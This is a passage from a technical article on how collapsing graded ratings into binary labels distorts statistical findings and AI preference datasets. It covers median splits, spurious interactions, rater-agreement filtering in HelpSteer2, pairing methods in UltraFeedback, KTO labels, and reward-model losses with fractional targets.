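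One way to check is to convert each pass rate to a position on a normal curve. Going from 50 to 69 percent is a move from 0 to 0.50, and going from 7 to 16 percent is a move from −1.48 to −0.99, so both groups moved by about half a standard deviation. This assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. You can test that assumption with grades but not with two labels, because each extra cutoff gives another estimate of the shift.

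Splitting the predictors can also create a false interaction, even if the team measures the outcome on a continuous scale. Maxwell and Delaney found that median splits do this when one of two correlated predictors has a curved effect, such as when gains in accuracy matter less as accuracy rises. Thoresen (2019) showed in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* that straight-line effects can also do this. For two normally distributed predictors split at the same cutoff, he proved that a false interaction appears unless the predictors are uncorrelated, the cutoff is at the median, or their effects cancel exactly.

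Suppose accuracy and clarity have a correlation of 0.50 and equal effects on satisfaction, and a team labels only the top fifth of answers "high" on each. Thoresen's formulas then give a false interaction about a quarter as large as either attribute's main effect, so clarity seems to matter less when an answer is accurate. Part of the reason is that accuracy varies more within the group labeled low on it. In that group, clear answers are more accurate than unclear ones by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with only 0.20 in the high group. More of accuracy's effect is therefore wrongly attributed to clarity in the low group.

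With skewed attributes the error can be much worse. In one of Thoresen's simulations, with a correlation of 0.70 and a cutoff at the 60th percentile, the false interaction was 70 percent as large as the main effects and had the opposite sign from the one in normally distributed data. The exemption for median splits rarely applies to human grades, because few five-point scales have a cutoff that divides the answers in half.

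Thoresen's real data show how easily such a finding could be published. He had the height of 377 Norwegian medical students and how fast each could breathe out. With height in centimeters, each extra centimeter went with about the same increase in breathing speed for men and women. He then labeled the tallest tenth of each sex as tall. Being tall now seemed to add 65 liters per minute for men and only 16 for women, a significant difference (p = .03). A researcher who had seen only the labels might well have looked for a biological explanation.

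### Two labels suggest two kinds of answer

When a team labels answers as sycophantic or not sycophantic, the data often appear to show two distinct kinds of answer, even if the underlying scores form a single continuous distribution. Splitting a normal distribution at the median gives two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. That is a very large difference by most standards, but there is no gap between the groups, and the most common score is right at the boundary.

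MacCallum and colleagues accept that some psychological traits may come in distinct types, but they insist that researchers have to test for types and not assume them. For example, researchers can use mixture models to check whether a set of scores looks like one distribution or two overlapping ones. Altman and Royston add that even if there are two real groups, the boundary between them isn't necessarily at the median.

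A search can also find a cutoff that predicts an outcome when the cases do not fall into two kinds. In *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist*, Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014) simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15 percent. Searching for the most significant threshold always produced one. When they repeated the search on healthier or sicker subsets of 500, the threshold followed each subset's average almost perfectly (r = 0.99).

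The same thing seems to have happened in published research. Giannoni and colleagues collected 33 studies that tested whether heart-failure patients below some level of peak oxygen consumption were more likely to die. Eighteen found a significant threshold, but it ranged from 10 to 18 milliliters per kilogram per minute and tracked the average peak oxygen consumption of each study's patients (r = 0.86). The other 15 had mostly tested thresholds far from their own patients' average. A team that looks for the helpfulness score at which users start accepting answers should likewise expect to find a threshold near the middle of whatever answers it collected, and a higher one next year if its models have improved.

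### The defense of median splits

The best-known recent defense of splitting comes from marketing research. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) argue that many researchers think in terms of groups, such as novices and experts, and that a comparison of two averages is easier to explain than a regression line. They accept that a split reduces statistical power but consider this a minor problem because researchers can collect larger samples. They consider false positives a serious problem, so they ran simulations to find out when splits produce them.

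They simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, 10,000 times each, and split one of two predictors at the median. The split weakened that predictor's own effect, as expected. It inflated the other predictor's effect only when the two were correlated, by an average of 0.026 at a correlation of 0.30 and 0.043 at a correlation of 0.50. In a second simulation, they crossed a split variable with a randomly assigned treatment that had no effect, and no false effect appeared. They conclude that a median split is "absolutely as good as" a continuous variable if the researcher is interested in group differences and the predictors are uncorrelated, but they recommend keeping the continuous scores if the predictors are correlated.

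Iacobucci and colleagues also consider Maxwell and Delaney's demonstration contrived, because its data set had only 16 cases and one predictor had a correlation of 0.996 with the outcome. The criticism is fair, but the bias also occurs with less extreme numbers, as the examples of length and politeness show. The figure of 0.043 is an average over many combinations, including those in which the split variable is unrelated to the outcome and so has no effect that could be wrongly attributed to the other predictor. In the length example, the false coefficient is 0.18. They also argue that a bias of 0.043 would rarely matter because detecting it would take a far larger sample than behavioral studies use. With 10,000 graded answers, though, it would be about four standard errors from zero.

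Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*, disputed the arguments and reported technical errors in the simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015) recommended regression on the continuous scores even when the predictors are uncorrelated, because a split still has drawbacks that are easy to avoid. In a rebuttal, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci and colleagues maintained that neither reply undermined their findings.

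Both sides accept that splitting a variable weakens its effect, and both advise against it when predictors are correlated. They disagree about whether easier communication is worth the lost statistical power in other cases.

For model outputs, the condition holds when a team randomly assigns prompts to two models and then splits the prompts by difficulty, so the split won't bias the overall comparison. But attributes of the same answer, such as accuracy, clarity and length, are usually correlated and so don't meet the defense's own condition. The check that Iacobucci and colleagues propose is also weak. They would let a researcher proceed if the correlation between the predictors is not statistically significant, but with 40 cases a correlation of 0.30 would pass.

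### Averages can mislead too

Keeping the grades doesn't prevent every false finding, because researchers usually then average them as if they were equally spaced, which Liddell and Kruschke warned about.

Whether model A or model B comes out ahead depends on how the grades are spaced. The gap between their average grades is the sum of the differences in the four rows of the first table: 15 + 20 + 10 − 35 = 10 points, or 0.10 of a grade in favor of A. Each row corresponds to one step on the scale, and the average gives all four steps the same weight. B is ahead if the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than about 1.3 times each of the others, but the grades alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

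A difference in spread can also look like a difference in quality. Take the cutoffs from the running example and two models with the same average latent score, one of them twice as variable as the other. The steadier model gets an average grade of 3.75 and the more variable one 3.47, because very good answers can't get more than a 5 while bad answers have several lower grades to fall into. With 400 answers from each model, a test on the averages would report a significant difference more than four times in five. Raising the variable model's latent average by 0.2 standard deviations makes it the better model on average, but its average grade is still only 3.60. (Good and bad labels would not help here. With 4 and 5 counted as good, the two equal models score 65 and 58 percent.)

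The top of the scale also creates false interactions. In the running example, an improvement of half a standard deviation raises the average grade from 3.75 to 4.22. On easier prompts, where answers already average 4.80, the same improvement raises the average only to 4.92, so a team could wrongly conclude that its new method has stopped working on them.

Ordinal regression doesn't assume that the grades are equally spaced, but the basic version does assume that the latent scores have the same spread in both groups. A team comparing a steady model with an erratic one needs a version that estimates each model's spread separately. The team should also publish the share of answers in each grade, which takes only five numbers per model and lets readers apply their own cutoff.

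## Where do alignment datasets lose their grades?

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) note in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that six well-known projects collected human feedback on scales of 3 to 19 points. Most of these projects trained on little more than the winner of each comparison. The table shows the original scale and the label used in training for ten datasets.

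| Dataset | Judgment collected | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Nine-point confidence that one summary is better | Winner only |
| WebGPT (2021) | Better, worse or equally good, with a strength | Winner only; ties count as 50/50 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | Winner and preference strength | Winner only; weakest preferences removed |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Winner and one of four strengths | Winner, plus a margin set by the strength |
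| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4's scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects | Best of four answers against a random one of the other three |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Winner and one of four strengths | Winner only; two weakest strengths removed |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Six levels, from −3 to +3 without a zero | Winner and a strength from 1 to 3; ties removed |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Same six levels | Ties released but not used for reward models |
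| Civil Comments (2019) | Four levels of toxicity | Toxic if at least half the raters said so |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | No harm, or minor, moderate or severe harm | Safe or unsafe |

### The early comparison datasets

The datasets from 2020 to 2022 are no longer used for training, but they set conventions that later teams followed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point scale. The scale measured how confident a rater was that one summary was better, not how much better it was. A rater can be certain that one of two nearly identical summaries is slightly better because it corrects a misspelled name.

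The reward model's loss used only the winner, but the team used the confidence levels in other ways. For each rater, it estimated the confidence level above which labels could be expected to agree with the researchers' own 80 percent of the time. It kept only labels above that level in the validation set for choosing among reward models. The team also tried training without low-confidence labels. These labels helped the reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

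In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. Raters recorded several judgments about each pair of answers, but training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equally good. According to OpenAI's notes on the released data, the verdict also had a strength, from −1 to 1, but the reward model used only its sign.

WebGPT kept ties as 50 percent labels. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. This average is 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers the same score and 1.13 when the scores differ by 2, so training pulls the scores of tied answers together.

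In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose between two responses and could indicate how strongly they preferred one. The researchers removed comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists this equal weighting as a remaining limitation of the standard method.

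Stiennon and colleagues' result suggests that removing the weakest preferences discarded useful information. But their raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with about 63 percent for Anthropic's raters, so the weak preferences in Anthropic's data may have contained more noise.

In Anthropic's harmlessness data, too, a winning response need not be good. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and then picked the *more* harmful of the two. The other response counts as the better one for training a harmless model, even if it is also harmful. The first batch of data had 42,000 of these comparisons, alongside 44,000 for helpfulness.

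### How Llama 3 dropped what Llama 2 had kept

Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) kept more of its grades. Raters marked the better response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the last option also covered "unsure". The loss then required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger.

Raters for Llama 3 again chose among four levels of preference, the weakest being "marginally better". In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) report that they removed the margin from the loss because it helped less as the data grew. They merged the top two levels and discarded pairs in the other two as too similar.

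Some Llama 3 raters also edited the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. The originally chosen response could then win against the rejected one in one pair and lose to the edited one in another. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" therefore describe a response's place in a pair, not its quality.

### HelpSteer2-Preference, step by step

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* documents unusually well how individual judgments became labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to judge each pair of responses. Each rater first graded both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then compared them on the six-level scale from −3 to +3 that HelpSteer3-Preference later reused. The team left out a tie option to keep raters from avoiding a choice, though raters could declare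 both responses invalid.

The team then reduced each set of judgments to one number:

1. It kept the three judgments closest to one another. From −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, it kept −1, 2 and 3.
2. It removed the task if those three differed by more than 2. The example has a spread of 4, so it goes. This step removed about 10 percent of tasks.
3. It averaged the three judgments and rounded to the nearest whole number. Judgments of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0.
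4. It removed tasks with an overall preference of 0, which were 22 percent of those left.

This left 7,118 pairs, roughly 70 percent of the original tasks. Each has a winner and a strength from 1 to 3, which the team used in two of the loss functions it tested.

Filtering the judgments raised agreement among raters, as measured by weighted kappa. This measure is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it counts large disagreements much more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments, 0.843 after keeping the closest three and removing wide spreads, and 0.878 after also removing the zeros.

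Most of that rise is built into the procedure, because the two filters together keep exactly the tasks on which the three retained raters favor the same response. Three raters who favor the same response are at most 2 points apart, and their average can't round to 0. If they disagree about the winner, either their spread is more than 2 or their average rounds to 0, so one of the filters removes the task.

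If three people judged every task by picking one of the six levels at random, they would all favor the same response on a quarter of the tasks, and weighted kappa on those tasks would be about 0.86. That figure would be 0.77 if −1 and +1 counted as one step apart instead of two. With five raters, at least three must favor the same response, so the spread filter can never remove a task. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore a much better guide to how well people agreed about these responses.

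Using only the three closest ratings can contradict the average, as a majority vote can. If two raters give −3 and three give +1, the procedure records a slight preference for the second response, with perfect agreement, although the average of all five ratings, −0.6, favors the first.

Because the raters both graded and compared the responses, the dataset shows what a team loses by building pairs from ratings. The overall preference correlated strongly with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). But when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A team with only the ratings would record those pairs as ties. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted ratings into pairs, and the Bradley-Terry models trained on those pairs performed comparatively poorly.

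The 45.5 percent doesn't prove that comparisons detect finer differences in helpfulness, since a rater could have preferred one of two equally helpful responses for being shorter or more accurate. The correlation of 0.90 may also be higher than separate groups of raters would have produced, because the same people made both judgments in one sitting.

Slight preferences made up 43 percent of the pairs with a winner. If the team had followed Llama 3's rule and dropped them, it would have lost about 3,000 of its 7,118 pairs.

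### The same scale in HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference applied the same scale and nearly the same procedure to a much larger collection, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters. It discarded a whole task if even one rater chose "neither response is valid", whereas the earlier project discarded only that rater's judgment.

Preference grades clustered near −2 and +2 for general, science and coding prompts. For multilingual prompts they clustered near 0, as grades had in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company supplying the raters may matter, because Scale AI's raters graded the first three groups and those from a company called Translated graded the multilingual one. But Scale AI had also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, so the company alone can't explain the pattern.

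The team's other explanation fits better. The multilingual prompts, like those in HelpSteer2-Preference, came from ShareGPT, whose conversations are older and often simpler, so models may differ less on them. Scale AI could also have changed its instructions between the two projects. Whatever the cause, a rule such as "drop slight preferences" would remove a larger share of the multilingual data than of the rest, which would change the mix of languages in the training set.

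### "Rejected" need not mean bad

UltraFeedback is one of the most widely used open preference datasets, but its original grades come from GPT-4, not people. For each of more than 60,000 prompts, GPT-4 graded four answers from a pool of 17 models. The usual training version labels the best answer as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that both answers in some pairs have the same score, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

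The rejected answers can be quite good. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset with the same prompts, answers from 30 newer models, and Qwen 3 235B as the judge. Under UltraFeedback's pairing method, the chosen answers averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the rejected ones 3.81. On the judge's helpfulness scale, a 3 means accurate and useful and a 4 means highly informative. GPT-4's grades for the original answers may differ.

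The researchers also formed pairs in other ways and trained models on the results. The gains below are improvements over the starting model, on scales where 1 is a perfect score:

| How the pair was formed | Mean chosen | Mean rejected | Gain for fine-tuned model | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four against a random other | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
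| Two answers likely to be best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Two answers with the least certain outcome | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |

When the researchers paired answers with the least certain outcome, the average *chosen* answer scored 3.67, lower than the average *rejected* answer under UltraFeedback's method. No one could tell this from the labels alone. The size of the gap between paired answers also affected the results, even though training used only which answer won. Pairing the best answer with the worst improved the fine-tuned model about three times as much as UltraFeedback's method did. The pattern is weaker for reward models, where the uncertain pairs did about as well as UltraFeedback's despite their small gap.

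A team should not necessarily discard close pairs it already has. Djuhera and colleagues filtered part of HelpSteer3's data, keeping only pairs whose reward difference was above the 60th percentile. This removed more than half the data, and average benchmark scores fell by 1.08 percent for one model and 0.67 percent for another. Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, could widen the gaps without losing any pairs because they chose one pair per prompt from 30 answers.

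Djuhera and colleagues tried selecting pairs with large gaps in reward-model score, but got better results by keeping only pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher. In UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the model's scores matched the recorded order in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the model's mistakes, but others probably come from close pairs, which a chosen-or-rejected label doesn't distinguish from clear ones.

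Rounding can erase differences even earlier, when the judge gives its grade. When Melikidze and colleagues' judge gave whole-number scores, both answers got the same overall score in 14.7 percent of pairs. The ties disappeared when the researchers instead averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a judge that assigns 70 percent to a 4 and 30 percent to a 5 produces a score of 4.3. Averaging also raised the judge's score on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, from 0.698 with only the most likely digit to 0.744.

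### Toxicity and severity

Attribute datasets lose their grades in a similar way, but the cutoff applies to a single text. Civil Comments, which Google's Jigsaw unit released, contains nearly two million comments from news sites. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the data. Raters could call a comment very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. Jigsaw then recorded the share of raters who picked either toxic level. In its 2019 competition for toxicity classifiers, it counted a comment as toxic if that share was at least half.

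The grades are therefore lost twice, once within each rater's answer and once across raters. Suppose ten people judge two comments. Five call the first toxic and five call it not toxic, so it scores 0.5 and is labeled "toxic". Four call the second *very* toxic and six find it hard to say, so it scores 0.4 and is labeled "not toxic". The second comment gets the same label as one that all ten people found harmless, although nobody said it was harmless.

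About 8 percent of the competition's training comments count as toxic at this cutoff. The released data still includes the share of raters who called each comment toxic, so a team can choose another cutoff or predict the share directly. But the share doesn't distinguish ratings of "toxic" from ratings of "very toxic".

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that labels each answer safe or unsafe and grades the harm in unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. Even minor harm makes an answer unsafe. The safe-or-unsafe label is enough for a filter that should block every harmful answer, but not for a team that must decide which failures to fix first.

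The dataset also records which of two answers is safer and, separately, which is more helpful. The safer answer may still be harmful, as in Anthropic's data, but in this dataset a team can use the severity grades to find those pairs and remove them or treat them differently.

### Making labels for KTO

Some training methods need a label for each answer instead of a winner for each pair. The best known is KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024), which makes the model more likely to produce answers labeled desirable and less likely to produce those labeled undesirable. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides such a label directly.

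Developers can also make the labels from existing data. With ratings, they choose a cutoff and call everything above it desirable. With pairs, they split each pair, so that the chosen answer becomes desirable and the rejected one undesirable. The two methods can label the same answer differently. The table uses the running example of 100 graded answers and assumes that pairs form at random between answers with different grades:

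| Grade | Share labeled desirable, cutoff between 3 and 4 | Share labeled desirable, from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | 0% | 19% |
| 4 | 100% | 54% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When the labels come from pairs, 46 percent of the answers graded 4 are labeled undesirable because they lost to a 5, while 19 percent of the 3s are labeled desirable because they beat something worse. A Bradley-Terry model would learn only that the 5 was better than the 4, but KTO treats the label as a judgment of the 4 on its own and trains the model away from it. KTO would also train the model away from UltraFeedback's rejected answers, even though they average 3.81 in the rebuilt version.

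The conversion works better in practice than the table suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs this way, and KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that trains on the pairs directly, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This shows that KTO can work well with such labels, but not whether labels from ratings would have been better.

A cutoff avoids the contradictory labels but usually produces groups of unequal size, such as 65 desirable answers and 35 undesirable ones in the example. KTO weights each group separately, and the KTO paper recommends choosing weights that give the two groups roughly equal influence. The weights correct for the difference in size but don't restore the grades within each group.

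## What can a reward model learn from the winner alone?

A reward model can in principle learn how much better one answer is than another from labels that record only the winner, because a much better answer wins more often than a slightly better one. If 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model puts their scores 1.39 apart. But this depends on the data including labels where the less popular answer wins. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the model has to infer how strong the preference is from similar pairs, and majority votes remove many of the labels that favor the less popular answer.

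### Recovering strength from win rates

Suppose many people compare A with B and a share p of them prefer A. If the reward difference is d, the average Bradley-Terry loss is:

Average loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability, σ(d), equals p, the share of people who prefer A. That happens at d = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.20 for a share of 55 percent, 1.39 for 80 percent and 2.94 for 95 percent. In the 80 percent case, the 20 percent who chose B keep d at 1.39. Without them, the loss would keep falling as d grew.

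The differences also add up across pairs. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C, the model puts A and C 2.77 apart and predicts that 94 percent would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, this training recovers the true scores up to a constant, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. If they don't, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. For example, 60 percent of people might prefer A to B, 60 percent B to C, and 60 percent C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so the closest fit scores all three answers equally.

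More data does not fix a model that fits the choices poorly. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when choices followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. They warn that the model may fit badly when the chosen answer is an edited version of the rejected one, as in some of the pairs Llama 3's raters produced.

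### One label per pair

If one answer wins 80 of 100 votes against another, the estimated difference in their scores is 1.39, give or take about 0.5. A single vote gives no estimate of the strength of the preference. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The first is compared with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once, and it has a 73 percent chance of winning that single comparison. Whichever answer wins, the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. There is therefore a 27 percent chance that the fitted model scores the third answer infinitely higher than the first, even though the third is worse.

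Real reward models' scores don't reach infinity because the models don't store a separate score for each answer. If a dataset has 1,000 different pairs with one correct answer each, and the correct answer wins 800 times, the model can learn that correctness adds about 1.39 to an answer's score. But the model can then learn the strength of a preference only by generalizing between pairs, which is difficult when raters see each comparison only once, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025).

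A reward model's loss on new data can start to rise after a single pass through the training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to pairs with too few comparisons. To fix it, they gradually replace each winner-only label with the model's own predicted probability during training. The model then learns the right probabilities for pairs with many comparisons and largely ignores pairs with few.

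Majority voting causes a different distortion. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a panel of five will choose A 68 percent of the time. If 80 percent prefer A, the panel will choose it 94 percent of the time. A model trained on many such votes would learn reward differences of 0.77 and 2.79 instead of 0.41 and 1.39. Both differences roughly double, so the model still assigns a larger difference to the stronger preference, but it is overconfident about both.

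Keeping all five votes avoids this. With three votes for A and two for B, the combined loss is five times the average loss above with p = 0.6, so the pair no longer counts the same as a 5–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on every vote in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Even so, the model gave a contested pair a smaller reward difference than an agreed pair only 44 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 49 percent. A model trained to predict how many raters would give each of HelpSteer2's five helpfulness grades reached 65 percent when it used those predictions to identify contested pairs.

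The MultiPref models learned something from winner labels about how close two answers were. The model trained on every vote gave its favored answer an average probability of 0.67 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.58 when most raters called the pair a tie.

### Fractional targets

A team with graded comparisons can put the grade directly into the loss. Liu and colleagues convert each grade to a number Z between 0 and 1 and train on:

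Loss for one pair = −Z × log σ(d) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−d)

If Z is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A tie has a Z of 0.5, as in WebGPT. "Slightly better" might have a Z of 0.75, which pulls the reward difference toward 1.10. (Other models give ties a probability of their own.)

Liu and colleagues make one assumption, that the average Z for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer, whatever scale the raters use. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the true weight.

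The loss is linear in Z, so with unlimited data only the average Z matters. Under the assumption, graded and winner-only labels therefore lead to the same reward model. Grades still help when data is limited, because they contain less noise.

Liu and colleagues prove this using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise. To calculate it, one attaches a random +1 or −1 to each training example and finds the model in the class whose losses correlate most strongly with those signs. The complexity is that correlation averaged over many sets of signs. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that a model with a low loss on its training data will also have a low loss on new data.

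They prove that finer feedback never has a higher Rademacher complexity than winner-only feedback, because a weighted coin flip can turn any grade into a winner. For example, a Z of 0.75 becomes a win for A with a probability of 75 percent. Winner-only labels are therefore equivalent to grades with extra noise, which a flexible model could fit by mistake. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference in complexity, which could be zero.

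### How much noise the grades remove

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A. The variance of the label measures how much it varies from one rater to the next:

| Scale | Labels that raters give | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 1 from 80%, 0 from 20% | 0.16 |
| Three levels | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.06 |
| Five levels, spaced by quarters | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.01 |

By this measure, one five-level label is as precise as the average of 16 winner-only labels. This loss is far larger than in the earlier calculations for ratings, where a good-or-bad split requires a third to a half more data.

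These favorable figures depend on raters using only the two levels nearest the true value. On the three-level scale, 60 percent of raters would choose A, 40 percent would call it a tie, and none would choose B, even though 20 percent of people prefer B. Raters would therefore have to report the population's preference instead of their own.

Real raters don't always agree. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. If 65, 12, 10, 4 and 9 percent of raters gave the five grades from 1 down to 0, respectively, the average would still be 0.80 but the variance would be 0.105. One graded label would then be worth about one and a half winner-only labels.

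### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, on a public set of 77,016 pairs. The labels in these experiments came from a much larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, rather than from people. The researchers used it to estimate the share of people who would prefer each answer, then generated winner-only, three-level and five-level labels from that share, always using the two nearest levels. The five levels were unevenly spaced, at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

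The results below are averages over five runs. "Similar pairs" are 1,024 held-out pairs from the same dataset, and RewardBench is a separate test of whether a reward model picks the better answer.

| Training labels | Llama, similar pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
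| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Winner only | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Grades made almost no difference on similar pairs but improved RewardBench accuracy by more than 3 points. Most of the gain came from adding a tie level, and the two extra levels added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The gain was smaller when Llama was trained with a hinge loss, which stops falling once the gap between the two responses' scores reaches a set size. With that loss, five levels beat winner-only labels by only 0.8 points.

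These experiments show that the method works when its assumption is true, because the labels were built to fit it. They also resemble training a small model to copy a large one. The labels came from the model then at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and an exact share passes on more of that model's judgment than a single simulated vote does, so human grades might help less.

The researchers also had to choose how much the simulated population disagreed. The large model's raw scores implied near-unanimous agreement on most pairs, so the researchers divided its reward differences by 6.7 to make a 60 to 70 percent majority typical. This matched the many weak preferences in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but it made the winner-only labels noisier. The variance of a winner-only label is 0.23 when 65 percent of people agree and 0.05 when 95 percent do.

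### Ties as training data

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and changed the share of ties:

| Ties | Pairs with a winner | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, test loss | Gemma, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32,768 | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 24,576 | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 16,384 | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
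| 75% | 8,192 | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Replacing three-quarters of the winner labels with simulated ties barely changed RewardBench accuracy. A team that discards its ties therefore loses useful data, at least if its ties are as informative as the simulated ones. A reward model can't learn from ties alone, because it can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

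The test losses changed much more than the accuracies. Without ties, both models had losses above 0.69, which is what a 50 percent guess on every pair would give, even though they picked the right answer in more than 92 percent of similar pairs. They had become extremely confident, so their few mistakes added a lot to the loss.

The likely cause is that the answer the large model favored never lost in this simulation. It either won or tied. Tang and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that the Bradley-Terry loss pushes reward differences toward infinity when a model can separate winners from losers perfectly. Ties counteract this by pulling some of the scores together.

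The winner-only labels in the first experiment did include upsets. The Llama model trained on them had a test loss of 0.574, compared with 0.571 when trained on exact shares. Winners alone were enough to recover the strengths of similar pairs almost perfectly.

### "Slightly better" need not mean 75 percent

Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that answer. Existing guidelines define it differently. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to use it when "the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference," and to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. Nearly everyone who follows the length rule will choose the same answer, while a matter of personal preference could divide people evenly.

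Preference strength is how much better one person finds an answer, and the share is how many people find it better. The two can differ widely, as in these invented examples, where "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and "better" as 1:

| Pair | Grades from ten raters | Share preferring A | Average Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrects a typo in B | 10 find A slightly better | 100% | 0.75 |
| A refuses a borderline request and B answers it | 5 find A better, 5 find B better | 50% | 0.50 |
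| A is a little more polished, but B is easier for beginners | 6 find A slightly better, 4 find B better | 60% | 0.45 |

In the last row, A wins the vote but the fractional target favors B. Which is right depends on whether the developer wants to satisfy the most people or account for how much each person cares.

If raters report their own preferences, a "slightly better" option usually violates Liu and colleagues' assumption. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer A, and all ten preferences are slight. The average Z is then 0.65 instead of 0.80, and the target reward difference is 0.62 instead of 1.39. The average stays at 0.80 only if as many raters find B slightly better as find A slightly better. Fractional targets may still be useful, since the developer may want a smaller reward difference for a slight preference. But graded and winner-only labels would not lead to the same reward model,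 and the theorem would not apply.

Asking raters to estimate the share directly would fit the assumption better, but it is a different task. If raters tend to overestimate how many people have the same taste as they do, averaging their answers won't remove the error.

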